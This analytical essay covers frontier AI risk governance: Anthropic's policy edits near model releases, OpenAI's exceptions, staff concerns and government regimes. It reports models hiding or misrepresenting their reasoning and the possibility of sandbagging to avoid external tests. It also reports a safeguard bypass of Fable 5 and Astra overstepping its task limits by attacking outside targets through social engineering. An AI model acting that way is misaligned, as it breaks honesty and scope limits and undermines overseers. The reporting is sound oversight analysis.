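Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. There is little evidence so far. On 10 February 2026, under its old policy, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. Two weeks later, under the new policy, it published its first Risk Report, with the same rating. If pressure to avoid a forced stop had kept the earlier rating low, one might have expected it to rise. However, the same people probably worked on both reports, and Karnofsky felt that pressure over other thresholds.

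Anthropic's later documents contain more admissions, such as its doubts about the June decision on new biological weapons and the two higher ratings in August. But its models also became far more capable in those months, so its ratings might have risen under any policy.

The new policy also keeps some penalties for crossing a threshold. If a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic may have to delay its work when it has a clear lead, and it must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public Risk Report. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. It says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". That is surely true, but assessors still have some reason to prefer a definition that the latest model doesn't meet.

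Whether candour helps depends on what happens after an alarming report. Williams and Freund point out that if a company reported unacceptable risk but defended releasing the model, the report would not have the effect of a pause. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that without a tripwire, danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. A company could reduce this problem by having testers report a probability and a different group decide what response it required, under a rule published beforehand. The testers would then have less reason to lower the number, though they would still know what it might lead to.

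### When rivals change the rules

Anthropic's policy has an appendix on how its obligations depend on other developers. Two of the three commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead disappears |
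| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the case in which rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the listed situations, but it isn't obliged to. The case with a careless rival may be the most likely one, because one careless company is enough to create it. If four rivals each independently had a 70% chance of providing strong evidence that they had contained the risk, the chance that all four would do so is 24% (0.7⁴). Companies also keep much of this evidence secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation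 it is in.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can now go first, whereas the old exception depended on a rival's conduct.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has an exception closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

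These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but they still allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Whether this would meaningfully increase the risk depends on how many attackers could use the rival's model instead, and OpenAI would make that estimate itself. Such a clause gives a company that wants to launch a reason to overestimate what its rival's model can do, as well as to underestimate what its own can do.

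### Staff who think executives underrate the risk

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described them to the reporter Madison Mills. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. It also reports that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff think the companies should stop training new models, while others think the problems can be solved.

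Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and the company may hold back "even when it costs us". As IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes, the employees are unnamed, and the article includes no executive's answer to the charge about profits.

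This article is the most direct evidence so far that executives may be discounting what their staff tell them, but it is secondhand, and alarmed people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. It also gives no example of an estimate that an executive heard and rejected. Executives may have accepted the same estimate as their staff but valued the benefits more, or worried more about what rivals would do. The gap between staff and executives resembles the one between NASA's engineers and managers, but Feynman had numerical estimates from both groups to compare.

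Other employees had spoken publicly. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports their appeal alongside statements of support from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders in the field.

### Executives who call for a slowdown

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the danger in public. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported "pacing" but said he didn't mean stopping, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He wrote that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness, and that OpenAI now prepared a safety case before some training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

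In late November, Altman backed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for shared limits based partly on perplexity. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki named neither an initial limit nor a starting date. Altman's support therefore committed OpenAI to very little.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026)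 reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

No threshold required the delay, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. That supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new products as usual during the autumn.

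The delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead, but investors gave no clear sign of objecting. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock at the close of trading that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay lasted six weeks and the existing models stayed on sale, so it is a weak test of whether Anthropic would do that.

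An executive can believe that the risk is high and still release a model because she expects rivals to release theirs. If that is her real reason, she isn't discounting the estimate, and she should welcome a rule that binds every company. Both Amodei and Altman say they would, but an executive gives up little by supporting a rule that nobody is about to adopt.

### Signs of discounting

Outsiders can't see what an executive believes, but they can look for patterns that reasonable disagreement wouldn't produce, such as a company changing its rules as a model nears the limits they set. Anthropic made several of its edits close in time to an important model.

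| Edit | Change | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, released later that month, the first model that needed this security |
| 24 February 2026 | The lower threshold for automated research disappears | Mythos Preview, in internal use from that day |
| 2 April 2026 | The threshold refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April |
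| 26 May 2026 | "Significantly help" with new biological weapons becomes replacing rare experts | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June |

These edits mattered because models were close to the earlier thresholds or may have crossed them. Two weeks before removing the lower research threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that models had crossed it. By the staff's estimate, Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold defined as a doubling of productivity. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced groups working on new weapons, which is close to the February wording.

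The edits also have innocent explanations. If a company releases a major model every six weeks, about a third of its edits would fall in the two weeks before a release by chance. According to Thomas, staff had discussed a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025, so Anthropic didn't write it for Mythos Preview. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which most readers would take to mean progress, not productivity. Anthropic also had little to gain from the May edit, because crossing the old threshold would have required safeguards much like those it added to Fable 5 anyway.

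The reason a company gives for editing a standard is more informative than the date of the edit. An edit based on a new experiment is less suspicious than one that relies on an old argument and comes just before a deadline. Anthropic excluded insiders in 2025 because few employees could steal a model and because it thought attackers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak. That argument may be correct, but it didn't depend on any new discovery, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard.

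Another warning sign is that a company scrutinizes bad news more strictly than good news. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If staff accept every reassuring result but repeat the test up to twice after an alarming one, they will clear a dangerous model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Each repeat may look like good scientific practice. OpenAI questioned Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but accepted the result of a fresh test. A company could publish how often it repeated tests after reassuring and alarming results, which would reveal a bias without revealing the tests.

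If an estimate falls from 10% to 4% after executives have set a launch date, and nobody has run a new test between the two estimates, the launch date is the most likely explanation. Anthropic's retroactive change in August was different because it raised the rating after the discovery that its filters had been off. Dated records of each estimate would make such cases easy to tell apart.

An executive who disagrees with the testers for good reasons should be able to name the step in their argument that she rejects and the result that would change her mind. She should also apply the same standard to other companies' models. A company could check this by giving her two unlabeled sets of test results, one from its own model and one from a rival's, and asking which model she would hold back.

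## What governments ask for and how they have responded

A company can stop checking its executives' judgement at any time unless a law requires it to continue. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what the largest developers must assess and disclose, while the US federal government relies on a voluntary programme. None of these governments requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, although US officials did change two releases in June 2026.

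| Regime | Estimate required | Who receives it | Who may block a release | Known blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Likelihood and severity of each systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer; the Commission can order a restriction or recall | None |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk, in a form the developer chooses | The public, in summary; a state office, for internal use | Nobody under this law | None |
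| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | Nobody under this law | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None; officials measure cyberattack ability | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Nobody under the order | Two releases changed by other means |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; the institute runs its own tests | The developer and, in part, the public | Nobody | None |

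### Europe's duty to decide

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

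Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company has to complete four steps before it puts a model on the European market. It first identifies the systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It then analyses each risk, which includes estimating how likely and severe the harm would be, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Next, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. According to the Commission, signatories also commit to deciding whether to proceed based on the result.

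The Code is the only regime in the table that requires an estimate of the harm itself. But a company can give the estimate in words, and it writes its own criteria for whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies each estimate a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and one has set its limit at 2% and the other at 0.5%. Only the first may launch, although both have followed the same procedure. The AI Office could object that 2% is too lax, but the Code sets no numerical limit that would support the objection.

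The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. That puts some of the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a model.

Each framework must also estimate, for every risk the company has divided into tiers, when the company will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. Such a forecast can turn out wrong within a year or two. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. If ten companies each forecast four risks, the AI Office would have 40 forecasts to score, enough to notice if dangerous capabilities regularly arrived earlier than companies predicted.

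Companies have to bring in independent evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or their model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. That judgement depends partly on benchmark scores, so a model that deliberately scored badly could avoid the outside tests that might have caught it.

The company sends its assessment to the AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval before launch. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have publicly used any of these powers against a leading model so far.

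A shortage of staff may be one reason. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development. Such an office can check whether a company completed every part of its assessment, but will struggle to tell whether the estimates are too low.

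### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses that assessment when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively within the company. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

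The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so the office may know more about internal use than any other outsider. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in most cases.

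No one can use California's SB 53 to stop a model's release. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The Midas Project relied on that rule when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but California does not seem to have imposed a penalty.

A fine of this size is small compared with the cost of complying. If compliance meant adding filters that cost $100 million, a company that cared only about the fine would not add them. The rule could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. But a formal finding that a company had broken its own safety policy would probably cost it more in lost customers than the fine.

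New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide whether a company's risk estimate justified releasing its model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and those amendments removed the prohibition.

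### A voluntary order from the White House

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their cyberattack abilities. Developers may give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

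The order was a compromise. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the earlier version would have allowed officials up to 90 days. BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the final order's shorter period a minor win for the technology industry.

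Section 3 of the order covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might not qualify for review. Officials measure what a model can do, but nobody has to estimate how likely harm is once the safeguards are in place. The section has no instructions for what to do if officials find a model too dangerous to release. It rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

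### Two releases that officials changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

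Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had not unlocked any of the abilities that made the new models dangerous.

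This argument from marginal risk is a good one for this particular trick, but officials could reply that if researchers got past the safeguards so soon after launch, someone else might soon find a more dangerous way. It is unclear which view the officials took. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, and the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it. Anthropic warned in a statement quoted by LBC (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

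Export controls were also a poor match for the danger. The order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from helping to repair it.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts harmless programming more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

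In late June, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked for such a restriction before a launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

The officials were more cautious than OpenAI's rating required. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws in two browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not completed an attack under the test conditions, so it stayed below the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave uncertainty about the tests as one reason for a phased release, but it also objected to this kind of government access becoming the default, so the officials' request was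 probably the deciding reason.

The limited release began on 26 June and the public launch followed on 9 July, after CAISI had run more tests. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but the government had just taken two of a rival's products off the market, which must have made its request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

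*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) collects the objections to this approach. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it. According to Axios's source, the administration defends the approach as a way to be sure companies have adequate safeguards for models this powerful.

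In both cases, the government changed a release because of a capability someone had found in the model. The evidence for this is stronger for GPT-5.6, where the reported reason was the capability itself. With Fable 5, officials reacted to a weakness in the safeguards, which mattered because of the capability those safeguards were meant to restrict. Officials published no probability of harm in either case, so nobody can say how high an estimate has to be before they intervene.

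### The secret framework and GPT-6 Astra

The administration finished its testing framework around the beginning of August but has not published it. The Next Web reports that the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could train a model on them. It is less clear what harm would come from publishing who decides, how long they have and what happens after a bad result.

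According to partial leaks reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which arguably need an early review most because a developer can't take them back after release. Open models trail the best closed ones, which may reduce the risk of excluding them, but the lag is short. UK AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

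Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". As CBS News points out, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The public doesn't know how long officials had with Astra, what they found, or whether they asked for changes. OpenAI says the delays it has described were its own decision.

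Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which was below the Critical threshold, but made no known request of this kind about Astra, which was above it. They may have thought Astra's stronger safeguards were sufficient, or OpenAI may have agreed in private to limit the most advanced cyber uses. Officials may also have become less willing to intervene after the criticism in June. Each explanation would imply something different about how the government treats estimates, and the secrecy makes it impossible to tell which is correct.

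The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before launch, and its main findings are public. The institute gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge through the software supply chain, for example by inventing identities, winning the trust of a project's developers and offering them malicious code. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

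Astra often thought about the limits of its task but still went beyond them. It frequently asked permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

In September, UK AISI wrote that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI, however, described Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Both can be true if Astra is very good at obeying explicit restrictions but worse at inferring unstated ones. Customers often leave such limits unstated, so the 12% may be more relevant to everyday use than the 0.4%.

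The findings do not appear to have changed the release. OpenAI published them in the system card on launch day, and nothing in the card suggests that the company delayed the launch or altered the model because of them. There were reasons to go ahead, since no real system was harmed and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which could have made it more willing to attack. But the institute was still testing whether this explained the behaviour. It could not make OpenAI wait for the results, because it tests models by agreement with developers and has no regulation to enforce.

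### One set of warnings, two political responses

President Trump has called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and points to the economic benefits of the AI boom. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, accepts that caution is warranted but thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic" and that companies should manage the risks themselves. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, speaks of "doomsday narratives". Opponents of a slowdown also argue that limits on American research would let China move ahead, according to CBS News.

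Trump's dismissal is hard to reconcile with his administration's conduct in June unless the two kinds of danger are considered separately. The officials who restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 worried about cyberattacks, which happen every day and can be demonstrated by testers. Trump used the word "hoax" about human extinction, which has no record of past cases. A person could reasonably demand more evidence for the second danger than for the first. But "hoax" is a much stronger claim than "unproven", and Trump has offered no estimate of his own to support it.

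Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems far beyond human ability, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters of such limits can cite the developers' own staff, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If people who build a technology believe that, it seems reckless to leave the decision to competing companies.

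The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objects that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI systems already in use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Neither camp's position depends much on estimates of a particular model's capabilities. Trump hasn't named a test result that would persuade him the danger is real, and a ban on listed traits would apply no matter how strong a company's safeguards were. But the bill does tie the legal consequence to something testers could look for.

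A third group has turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal.

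Such statements show that executives knew about a possible danger, but not how dangerous a specific model is, so the plaintiffs will probably need other evidence to justify stopping one. The suit could also make companies less candid. If lawyers can quote an executive's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe in court, the executive may call the risk "low but not negligible" next time, or write nothing down. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting estimates that developers make in good faith, while still punishing false ones.

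### Power without a standard

Governments that have not intervened in releases have lacked either the authority to do so or the means to assess models independently. Britain's institute had relevant findings about Astra but no authority to act on them. California receives assessments but can only punish a company for breaking disclosure rules or its own promises. The European Commission can now recall a model, but it relies on the company's assessment and has only a small staff to judge it.

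The US government had early access to models and, as Anthropic's experience showed, could take one off the market within hours, but it had no public rule connecting the two. Anthropic has proposed part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in the form of a common score for ways around a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much ability a workaround unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the workaround described there would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

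Anthropic would benefit from a scale that makes its own case look minor, so someone else should decide what score justifies a recall. But if officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they would have had to explain which part of Anthropic's assessment they rejected. Similarly, a company that receives a request like the one about GPT-5.6 could ask what result would end the restriction, and then run that test.
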